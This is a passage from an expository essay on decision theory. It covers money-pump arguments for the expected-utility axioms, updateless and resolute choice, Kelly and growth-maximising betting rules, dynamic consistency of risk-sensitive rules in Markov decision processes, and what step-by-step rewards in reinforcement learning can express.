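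Alternatively, the agent might change its preferences when it adopts the plan, so that it later wants the gamble. Gustafsson answers that this protects the agent only by getting rid of the preferences being criticised. Or the agent might make itself unable to deviate from the plan. That requires an extra option in the decision tree, and the exploiter can choose a tree where this option is missing or too expensive.

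*On The Independence Axiom* replies that the dilemma doesn't apply to someone whose preferences were always about the whole course of events. Such an agent needn't act against its preferences or change them. Gustafsson discusses a similar position, in which outcomes include facts about the plan and about what the agent could have had. He objects that the lost £100 is a sunk cost by the time the agent chooses, so it is irrational to let it affect the choice.

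He acknowledges that this is a substantive restriction on what an agent may care about, which a purely formal decision theory wouldn't impose. That weakens the argument a good deal, since money pumps were supposed to expose inconsistency without telling anyone what to value. The parent can say that the daughter had a fair chance, which remains true after the toss. But it's much harder to say why failing to win £100 should make a 65% chance of £20 better than £10. The case for resolute choice seems to depend on whether the agent can give a reason like the parent's.

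### Caring about what didn't happen

Garrabrant defends violations of independence in a 2022 comment that the essay quotes. As far as he knows, every argument for utility assumes that "whenever you make an observation, you stop caring" about the possible worlds where it went differently. An updateless agent still cares about those worlds. It looks for the policy that is best across all the worlds it considered possible at the start, and acts on that policy whatever it observes.

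This goes further than resolute choice, since the agent follows the best policy even if it never thought about the matter beforehand. Alice and Bob, for instance, would refuse to pay a penny to exchange Atlanta for Boston after the California job fell through, because they still count Bob's gains in the worlds where he got the job. An exploiter therefore can't profit by waiting for them to change their minds.

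The essay concludes that the most coherent agents may be those that violate independence. Several readers doubted this. One argued that an updateless agent can still satisfy independence if it ranks whole policies and assigns each result an ordinary numerical utility. Another, who helped to develop updateless decision theory in 2009, recalled that the original write-up used expected utility for uncertainty about mathematics, though only as a "temporary placeholder". Updateless choice lets an agent violate independence without being money-pumped, but an agent that satisfies independence doesn't need it. In the Allais trees, an expected-utility maximiser makes the same choices whether or not it updates.

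### Refusing free information

An expected-utility maximiser never loses on average from free information, because it can always ignore what it learns. *Nonexpected Utility as Aversion of Information* (Wakker, 1988) proves the converse, that anyone who violates independence but has complete, transitive and continuous preferences will sometimes refuse free information.

Suppose a coin toss decides whether the rank-dependent agent receives £100. If it doesn't, the agent gets either £10 or a 65% chance of £20, whichever it has picked. It may look at the coin before picking. If it looks and has lost, it will take the £10, which makes the whole gamble worth £32.50 to it beforehand. If it doesn't look, it can pick the 65% chance of £20, which makes the gamble worth £33.61. It would therefore pay up to £1.11 to avoid seeing the coin.

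People have ordinary reasons to avoid information, such as fear of bad news or of responsibility. Wakker sets these aside, arguing that they belong in the description of the outcomes. He admits that this may look circular, because a defender of independence could explain any violation by saying that the information changed something else the agent cared about. He suggests that on that reading the paper is more a proposal about how to set up decision problems than a proof that independence is rational.

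Wakker also emphasises that he doesn't assume dynamic consistency. The agent must be able to foresee its later choice of £10, but it needn't approve of that choice. The argument assumes, however, that the later choice is forward-looking. A resolute agent can look at the coin and take the gamble anyway, so the information does it no harm. Wakker's theorem applies to the same agents as the money pump in which the exploiter charged £1 to go away. It may be more persuasive, because it needs no exploiter, and even a free test result from a doctor could harm the agent.

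### Cyclic preferences

An agent that chose whichever investment would probably return more preferred red to blue, blue to green, and green to red. In the textbook money pump, an agent with these preferences starts with red, swaps it for green, swaps green for blue, and then pays a small fee to exchange blue for red. An agent with foresight avoids this pump. It sees that accepting blue would lead to red less a fee, which it likes less than green, so it stops at green before paying anything.

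Gustafsson's improved version puts the fee at the beginning. The exploiter offers to go away if the agent pays 1% of its money. If the agent refuses, the exploiter will offer blue in exchange for red. If the agent refuses that too, the exploiter will offer green in exchange for red.

The agent reasons backwards from the last offer, where it would accept green. The middle offer is so a choice between blue and green, and the agent would take blue. Refusing to pay therefore leads to blue. Even after the 1% fee, red is more likely than not to return more than blue, so the agent pays. It ends up with red less the fee, when it could have kept all of red by refusing every offer.

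This pump works against sophisticated agents and needs only modest assumptions about their reasoning. People disagree about how an agent should expect itself to behave after making an irrational choice. Here the agent's payment ends the sequence, so Gustafsson only has to assume that the agent trusts its own rationality as long as it has made no mistake. A resolute agent could still refuse all three offers, but in refusing the last it would keep red despite preferring green. The rule that ignores small differences in the chance of ruin also produces cyclic preferences, and the same kind of pump works against an agent that follows it.

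Some violations of transitivity involve no cycle of strict preferences. In Gustafsson's example, a coffee drinker can't taste the difference between one and two lumps of sugar, or between two and three, but prefers three lumps to one. Gustafsson uses gambles that depend on three events to construct a strict cycle.

| Gamble | First event | Second event | Third event |
|---|---|---|---|
| G | 1 lump | 2 lumps | 3 lumps |
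| H | 2 lumps | 3 lumps | 1 lump |
| K | 3 lumps | 1 lump | 2 lumps |

G is as good as H in the first two events and better in the third. If this makes G better than H overall, then by the same reasoning H is better than K, and K is better than G. These comparisons form a cycle, so the improved pump applies. The extra premise, that a gamble is better if it is better in one event and no worse in the others, is plausible, but the argument is less direct than the one against a strict cycle.

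### Options that can't be compared

The limit-growth rule can't rank steady growth at 1% against a coin toss at the start that gives either 2% growth or no growth. It can't rank the toss against steady growth at 0.9% either, although 1% is better than 0.9%. An agent that follows this rule might exchange 1% for the toss and then, before the coin lands, exchange the toss for 0.9%. It has no preference between the options in either exchange, yet it ends up with a lower growth rate than it started with.

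The agent doesn't have to make both exchanges, however. If it stops after the first, the exploiter has only traded one thing for another. Gustafsson tries to turn this risk into a proper money pump by adding a principle of precaution. Under this principle, an agent shouldn't pass up an option if the choices it would then be free to make could leave it with something worse but never with anything better.

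Suppose the agent has steady growth at 1% and knows that the exploiter will make four offers, stopping as soon as it accepts one.

| Offer | In exchange for steady growth at 1% |
|---|---|
| First | Steady growth at 0.9% |
| Second | Steady growth at 0.8% |
| Third | The toss between 2% and 0% |
| Fourth | The toss between 1.9% and −0.1% |

At the fourth offer, the agent is free to accept or refuse. Refusing the third could therefore leave it with the worse toss and can't lead to anything it prefers to the better one, so precaution requires it to accept the third. At the second offer, it is free to choose between 0.8% and the better toss. Refusing the first could therefore leave it with 0.8% and can't lead to anything it prefers to 0.9%, so precaution requires it to accept the first, although it could have kept 1% by refusing all four.

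The result depends on how the agent chooses between incomparable options. Suppose it plans to keep the 1%, and knows that it will follow a plan whenever it has no preference for deviating. Then it can safely refuse every offer. Unlike the resolute agents above, it never acts against a preference. Gustafsson replies that deviating at the fourth offer wouldn't be irrational, so rationality doesn't require the agent to stick to the plan. But the agent can still refuse safely if it knows that it will stick to the plan, even though rationality doesn't require it to.

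Gustafsson anticipates this response and argues that an agent that exchanges 1% for the toss and then the toss for 0.9% must have made a mistake. Since the second exchange is blameless in itself, the mistake must be the first, whatever the agent does afterwards. This implies that an agent can be irrational to take a step it correctly expects to be harmless, which seems a better reason to doubt the principle than to doubt the agent's rationality.

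An agent can also avoid exploitation by settling every such choice with a fixed utility function that agrees with the preferences it does have. If every option is a lottery over growth rates, an agent that follows the limit-growth rule could use the average growth rate as this function. It would then behave just like an agent with complete preferences.

The money-pump argument for completeness is therefore weak, and other money-pump arguments assume completeness. Gustafsson relies on it when he argues for full transitivity and for the strong form of independence that the representation theorem requires. His arguments against strict cycles and outright reversals of preference don't assume it.

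### Paying to remove a tiny risk

For continuity, Gustafsson claims only an argument that is "almost" a money pump. An agent that puts avoiding ruin above everything else will pay a fixed sum, say £100, to remove any chance of ruin, however small. An exploiter can therefore choose a tiny risk, collect £100 for removing it, and be almost certain never to give up anything in return. An agent that puts some great prize above everything else will likewise pay £100 for an arbitrarily small chance of it.

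But neither agent pays for something it could have kept for free. The cautious agent gets a real reduction in risk, on terms it would accept again. Gustafsson concedes that the principle against such payments may be less plausible than the one against ordinary exploitation. The complaint is really that the price is absurd, but a defender of lexicographic rules already accepts that price. The argument also depends on completeness, transitivity and independence, so it adds little for anyone who doubts one of them.

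### Are growth maximisers resolute?

The expected-log rule satisfies all the axioms, so none of these pumps can exploit it. An expected-log bettor also never refuses free information. If it reconsiders its bets halfway through a series, it makes the same choices as before, because its ranking of bets doesn't depend on its current wealth.

*On The Independence Axiom* claims that growth maximisers are safe from exploitation for a different reason, which is that they are resolute choosers: they evaluate a whole trajectory and then carry out the strategy. One reader objected that any dynamically consistent agent sticks to its plan, including one that satisfies independence. Supporting the claim would require a case in which a growth maximiser sticks to its plan even though re-evaluating halfway through would favour a different one. There is no such case for a Kelly bettor, so resoluteness doesn't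 explain why it is safe.

An agent that follows the growth-per-day rule can be exploited if it re-evaluates its options partway through. It prefers the four-day option B to the one-day option A when there is an even chance of being stuck with the slow option C, but prefers A once it has escaped C. It would then give up a fifth of A's gain to switch. If it did so every time, its overall growth would fall from 0.214 a day to 0.073. To avoid this, it must keep valuing each day at 0.214, the growth rate for the whole policy, and so stick with B.

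An agent that follows the limit-growth rule can be drained by repeated requests for half its wealth. Agreeing to any finite number of these requests doesn't change its long-run growth rate, so it doesn't mind. This isn't a money pump, since the agent loses nothing it cares about. But if it agrees in every round for ever, its growth rate falls by log 2, or about 0.693 a round, which it cares about very much. No single refusal would prevent this loss, so the agent has to choose a policy for the whole series.

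An endless series of offers can cause problems even for an agent with ordinary preferences. Gustafsson considers an exploiter who keeps offering more money, but takes it all back, plus a fee, from anyone who accepts every offer. Each offer looks worth accepting. He answers that an agent with foresight can't be required to accept them all, because if it were, accepting the first would lead to a loss.

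### What the rest of the population gets

Under the population-growth rule, the members who meet a different fate are real, which is a clear reason to take them into account. Sadowski and Sarver (2026) extend Robson's model to members who receive private information before they act, in *An Evolutionary Perspective on Updating Risk and Ambiguity Preferences*. They find that the behaviour that maximises population growth is dynamically consistent but systematically violates forward-looking choice.

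Sadowski and Sarver illustrate this with a small version of Ellsberg's urn. It contains one black ball and two others, which are equally likely to be both red, both yellow, or one of each. The urn is the same for the whole population, but each member draws its own ball. Each member learns whether its ball is yellow and, if it isn't, bets on red or black. Suppose a winning bet brings three offspring and a losing one brings none. The table shows the average number of offspring per member, including those who drew yellow.

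| Yellow balls bring | Others bet on | Two red | One red, one yellow | Two yellow | Long-run growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 offspring | Red | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 offspring | Black | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1.82 |
| None | Red | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| None | Black | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A member who has learned that its ball isn't yellow should bet on red if yellow balls win, and on black if they don't. What yellow balls bring still matters because other members have drawn them. When yellow balls win, betting on red does well in exactly the urns where few members have a yellow ball, which evens out the population's growth. A forward-looking member would ignore what yellow balls bring, because it can no longer draw one itself.

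Red and black are equally likely for a member whose ball isn't yellow, so following the population's plan doesn't reduce its expected number of offspring. An observer who saw only that member's remaining options would see no reason for it to prefer one colour to the other, or for that preference to change with the value of a yellow ball.

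## Which rules can be followed one step at a time?

An agent with two options at each of 30 dates has over a billion possible sequences of choices. Dynamic programming finds the best plan without comparing every sequence. The agent starts at the last date and finds the best choice in every situation, or state, it might face. It then moves back a date, takes those later choices as given, and repeats. With ten possible states at each date, this requires only 300 comparisons.

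For an agent that maximises the expected sum of its rewards, the value of being in state s at date t is

Vₜ(s) = max over a of {r(s, a) + E[Vₜ₊₁(s′)]},

where r(s, a) is the immediate reward from action a, and s′ is the next state, which may depend on chance. This works because today's reward and the value of what remains simply add up. Many rules for ranking gambles don't let an agent split the value of a plan in this way.

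### Looking no further than the next bet

Logarithms turn compounding into a sum with one term per round, so today's stake affects only today's term. A bettor who maximises expected log wealth and reinvests everything can therefore choose today's stake without considering later rounds. Economists call such a rule myopic. Hsieh and Barmish (2017), in *On Kelly Betting*, derive this for independent rounds with the same chances, but it also holds when the odds change, and even when today's result affects tomorrow's opportunities.

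Power utility can be followed one step at a time only when returns are independent over time. Suppose an agent that can't borrow bets on the coin toss that multiplies the stake by 1.5 or 0.6. Depending on how the coin lands, the agent may then get an investment that is certain to double all its wealth. The table gives the best stake on the toss.

| Utility of final wealth W | No doubling | Doubling after heads | Doubling after tails |
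|---|---|---|---|
| √W | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| log W | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| −1/W (Harriet) | 12.5% | 0% | 51% |

If the doubling follows heads, Harriet will already be rich when she wins, so she stakes nothing. If it follows tails, it makes up for a loss, so she stakes half her wealth. The square-root agent does the opposite, staking more when the doubling follows heads because its winnings will then be doubled. For the expected-log bettor, the doubling adds log 2 whatever the stake, so it doesn't affect how much to bet.

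Even an expected-log bettor must look ahead if today's choice changes which bets are available tomorrow, for example because a later bet has a minimum stake. The bettor must also calculate each round's best stake accurately. Hsieh and Barmish consider a bet that gains 15% with probability 95% and otherwise loses 95%. The best stake is two thirds of the bettor's wealth, which raises log wealth by an average of 0.040 a round. A common approximation, based on the average return and the average squared return, gives a stake of 143% of wealth. A bettor who uses this approximation but cannot borrow stakes everything, and log wealth then falls by an average of 0.017 a round.

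The logarithm also stops being myopic when gains are fixed sums. Megiddo's *Remarks on Utility in Repeated Bets* (2023) describes an agent with utility log(1 + x), where x is its total winnings, that chooses between $400 for sure and an even chance of $1,000 or nothing. The agent takes the $400 if it is offered the choice once. If it is offered the choice twice in a row, it does best to take the $400 both times, which gives a utility of 6.69, compared with an expected utility of 6.62 if it starts with the gamble. But if it had started with the gamble and won, it would gamble again.

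If the agent has to commit to six bets at once, gambling on all six has an expected utility of 7.81, while taking the $400 six times has a utility of 7.78. An agent that added up the utilities of the separate bets would instead take the $400 every time, however many bets there were. Megiddo concludes that utility can't be added across bets, and that simultaneous and sequential bets need different treatment, because an agent betting in sequence can respond to what it has won.

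Megiddo also argues that, because of the law of large numbers, any such agent must eventually prefer to gamble every time. Samuelson criticised this inference in 1963. An agent with utility −e^(−x/1000) values each gamble at about $380, and for exponential utility these values add up over independent bets, so it takes the $400 every time, even if it must commit to a million bets at once.

### Rules that can ignore the past

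That agent follows the entropic rule, which suits dynamic programming unusually well. In *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes*, Marthe, Garivier and Vernade (2023) study agents that care about their undiscounted total reward. Among rules that respond continuously to changes in the distribution of that total, they find that agents can always optimise only the entropic rule and the ordinary average by working backwards from the last date.

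The proof shows that a rule must satisfy independence if it can be followed one step at a time. When the agent chooses an action in one state, it can't take into account what it would have received in the others, so mixing in those other prizes must not change the ranking. Adding the same sum to every outcome must not change the ranking either, or the best choice would depend on how much the agent had already collected. Independence and continuity rule out everything except expected utility, and the condition about fixed sums restricts the utility function to linear or exponential.

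Applied to log returns, these rules become the expected-log rule and the power utilities. Harriet and the square-root agent therefore don't need to remember how much wealth they have, although they may need to look ahead.

*RASR* (2022) calls the same advantage a "tower property", meaning that replacing each later gamble with its entropic value leaves the value of the whole plan unchanged. The ordinary average also has this property, but quantiles and tail averages don't. *Dynamic risk measures* (2010) reports that the entropic measure with a constant γ is the only dynamically consistent one among convex risk measures that depend only on the probabilities of outcomes and take every possible loss into account.

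Discounting complicates this. Suppose a pound received at date t counts as only βᵗ pounds, where β is less than 1. Discounting shrinks the stakes of a gamble at that date, so an entropic agent treats it as if its own risk aversion were γβᵗ instead of γ. With γ = 0.1 and β = 0.9, the agent's best plan is to choose £10 for sure over a 65% chance of £20 at dates 0 to 4, and to choose the gamble from date 5 onwards.

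If the agent restarted its count from zero at date 5, it would take the £10. *Iterated risk measures for risk-sensitive Markov decision processes with discounted cost* (2012) points out that such preferences change "simply because the time has passed". The agent can avoid the reversal by keeping track of the original date and adjusting its risk aversion accordingly. Marthe and colleagues credit this method to Chung and Sobel, though their formula has the wrong sign in the exponent, which would make the agent more cautious over time.

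Many applications call for a policy that is the same at every date. *Reinforcement Learning for Exponential Utility* (2026) develops algorithms to find the best policy of this kind. However, a policy that changes over time can be worth more. If the agent above faces its choice at every date for ever, always taking the £10 is worth £100 and always gambling is worth about £105, but switching at date 5 is worth about £109.

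### Rules that need a memory

An agent that follows a mean–variance rule can reverse its own plan within two steps, even without discounting. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which an agent first receives £0 or £1 by chance and then chooses between £0 and £1. Suppose the chances are equal and the agent scores each plan by the mean of its total minus three times the variance. At the start, the best plan is to choose £1 after receiving £0 and £0 after receiving £1, which guarantees a total of £1 and scores 1. Always choosing £1 scores 0.75. But once the agent has received £1, choosing another £1 scores 2 and choosing £0 scores 1, so it abandons its plan.

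| Plan | Possible totals | Mean | Variance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always take £1 | £1 or £2 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Take £1 only after receiving £0 | £1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The best plan is to turn down a free pound after good luck. But by then the agent faces no more uncertainty, so it will take the pound if it scores its options again. An agent that foresees this knows it will end up with the plan worth 0.75.

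The agent can avoid the reversal by setting a target m at the start and maximising E[X − 3(X − m)²], where X is its total. With m = 1, a total of £1 scores 1 and a total of £2 scores −1, so the agent still refuses the pound. It needs to remember only the target and how much it has received.

The same approach works for the average of the worst half of outcomes. An agent using this rule prefers a 65% chance of £20 to a sure £10 while it still has an even chance of getting £100 instead, but prefers the sure £10 once the £100 is ruled out. If it keeps its initial target of £20 and compares expected shortfalls from that target, it sticks with the gamble, because the shortfall is £7 for the gamble and £10 for the sure sum.

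Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, generalise this method, which Bäuerle and Ott introduced for tail averages. They add to the state a "stock" that records the rewards so far relative to a starting value such as a target. An agent can then optimise any expected utility of its total reward over a fixed number of undiscounted steps. They also trained a single agent that could reach various specified scores in the video game Pong, depending on its stock. Marthe and colleagues caution that such methods need much more computation because of the extra dimension.

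An agent that doesn't track something like a stock may have to remember its whole history. *Risk-averse Total-reward MDPs with ERM and EVaR* (2024) notes that quantile and tail-average rules require policies that depend on the past, and recommends a related rule called entropic value at risk. For each value of γ, this rule takes a gamble's entropic value and subtracts a penalty that is larger for smaller γ. It then scores the gamble by the highest result. The rule isn't dynamically consistent, but *RASR* shows that an agent can find the best plan by solving the entropic problem for each γ and comparing the results.

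An agent can also prevent reversals by applying a risk-sensitive rule afresh at each step instead of to the total. *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria* (2023) contrasts the two approaches. Suppose each of ten coin tosses pays £1 for heads, and the rule values a gamble at the average of its worst half of outcomes. Applied to the total, the rule values the ten tosses at £3.77, but applied step by step it values them at nothing, because the worst half of every single toss is tails. The step-by-step version is dynamically consistent, but it doesn't reduce compound lotteries, and it makes the agent far more cautious when the same risk comes in many small steps.

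*Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization* (2026) instead starts with a policy and constructs risk measures for each stage under which the policy remains optimal. This is possible for any policy that no other policy uniformly beats. Since so many policies are consistent under some set of measures, consistency alone is weak evidence that an agent's attitude to risk is reasonable.

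### Plans without an end

An infinite horizon has no last date to work back from. One solution is to maximise the long-run average reward but, like the limit-growth rule, this ignores any finite run of losses.

Bowling and colleagues use a more sensitive comparison, in which one policy is at least as good as another if its expected total is at least as high from some date onwards. This detects an early loss, but it can't rank two policies whose expected totals keep overtaking each other for ever.

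Another solution is to look for a Blackwell-optimal policy, which is best for every discount factor close enough to 1. *Risk-Averse Markov Decision Processes through a Distributional Lens* (2022) explains that such policies exist for risk-neutral agents in simple settings, but that risk aversion can make them hard to obtain.

Discounting doesn't always make it safe to judge an endless plan one step at a time. In an example from Ávila Pires and colleagues, an agent cares only whether its total discounted reward is above zero. Each day it can either take a reward of 1 and stop, or wait. A delayed reward is smaller but still positive, so waiting one more day is as good as stopping now if the agent eventually stops. But an agent that always waits gets nothing. The problem comes from the jump in utility at zero. Ávila Pires and colleagues prove that their method works with discounting if, among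 other conditions, there is a limit to how fast utility can change with reward.

### Putting safety first at every step

A lexicographic agent can plan backwards. In each state, it keeps only the actions with the highest chance of avoiding disaster, then chooses among them by expected reward. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) prove in *Beyond Scalar Rewards* that such an agent always has a fixed policy that is best from every starting state, provided that there are finitely many states and actions and the discounting takes a suitable form. An agent can therefore give up continuity and still plan one step at a time.

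An agent can't always follow a cap on risk one step at a time. Suppose it may accept at most a 1% chance of ruin, and its fastest-growing option has a 2% chance. Its best plan may be to toss a fair coin between this option and a safe one. But if the risky option comes up, the agent faces a 2% chance of ruin. If it applies the cap again, it has to toss the coin again, and the same happens each time the risky option comes up.

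In practice, estimation errors break the exact ties that filtering relies on. If two actions both have a 99% chance of avoiding disaster, an agent that estimates their chances as 98.99% and 99.01% may reject the first, even if it earns ten times as much. Shakerinava and colleagues cite earlier algorithms that allow some slack in each objective. If the slack applies separately at each step, it can accumulate. For example, giving up a tenth of a percentage point of safety at each of a hundred steps raises the chance of disaster by almost ten points.

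If an agent faces a single known problem with finitely many possible policies, a large enough finite penalty for disaster selects the same policy as a lexicographic rule that puts avoiding disaster first. But the size of the penalty depends on the problem, while the lexicographic rule applies to every problem without adjustment. This is the rule's main advantage for someone who must specify an agent's goals before knowing what it will face.

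### What can step-by-step rewards express?

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by giving it a numerical reward after each action. The computer scientist Richard Sutton's "reward hypothesis" is that any goal can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of such rewards. Several theorems make this precise by starting from preferences over lotteries whose outcomes are sequences of events, called histories.

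The four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms guarantee a utility for each history, but the utilities of different histories might be unrelated. In *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) study which further axioms let an agent build up a history's utility from single events. In the table, r is the reward for an event and u is the utility of what follows.

| Addition to the axioms | Utility of an event and what follows | Example |
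|---|---|---|
| Memorylessness | r + m × u, with m above 0 | −1/W |
| Temporal γ-indifference | r + γ × u, with γ from 0 to 1 | Discounted reward |
| Additivity | r + u | log W |
| Path-obliviousness | Depends only on the first and last states | Winning at chess |
| Memorylessness, without continuity | A list of such utilities, in order of priority | Avoiding ruin first |

Memorylessness means that a shared past never changes the ranking of two futures. Harriet satisfies it when events are returns on her wealth. If we add 1 to her utility, so that no change in wealth counts as zero, then

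1 − 1/(R₁R₂) = (1 − 1/R₁) + (1/R₁)(1 − 1/R₂).

Her reward for a return R is 1 − 1/R, and she multiplies all later rewards by 1/R. She therefore cares more about later returns after a loss than after a gain.

Additivity requires every multiplier to be 1. Among the power utilities and the logarithm, only the logarithm satisfies it. Additivity implies that an agent finds one sure doubling of its wealth as good as an even chance of two doublings or none. Harriet prefers the sure doubling, and the square-root agent prefers the gamble. Additivity therefore already contains the logarithm's attitude to risk, so it can't provide a separate reason to adopt the Kelly rule.

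Bowling and colleagues' axiom, temporal γ-indifference, allows multipliers that differ between events but never exceed 1. They prove that a preference over histories satisfies this axiom and the original four if and only if it maximises expected reward with such multipliers. Harriet does not meet this condition, because losing 40% of her wealth multiplies the importance of later returns by 1.67.

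Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, ask what a single reward function can express when the states and discount factor are fixed. They require it to rank all policies correctly, since learning algorithms often don't find the best one. For an agent with several objectives, they prove that such a reward function exists only if the agent maximises a weighted sum of them, which excludes lexicographic priorities and caps except in trivial cases. They also consider whether changing a risk-neutral agent's rewards can make it risk-averse. If the discount factor is at least 0.5 and every sequence of states and actions counts, no new reward function makes the total reward a logarithmic, exponential, quadratic or other curved function of the old total.

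These limits depend on what the state records. If the state includes current wealth and there is no discounting, an agent with any utility function u for final wealth can receive the reward u(W′) − u(W) whenever its wealth changes from W to W′. The intermediate terms cancel, so the rewards add up to the utility of final wealth minus that of initial wealth. Megiddo calls this difference "conditional utility" and uses it to solve sequential bets.

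A richer state helps mean–variance and tail-average rules less. Bowling and colleagues attribute the refusal of the free pound to a violation of their own axiom, and suggest adding information about the past to the state. With a suitable target, this lets the agent find its best plan. But these rules also violate independence, so even a reward that depends on the entire history can't reproduce their full ranking of lotteries.
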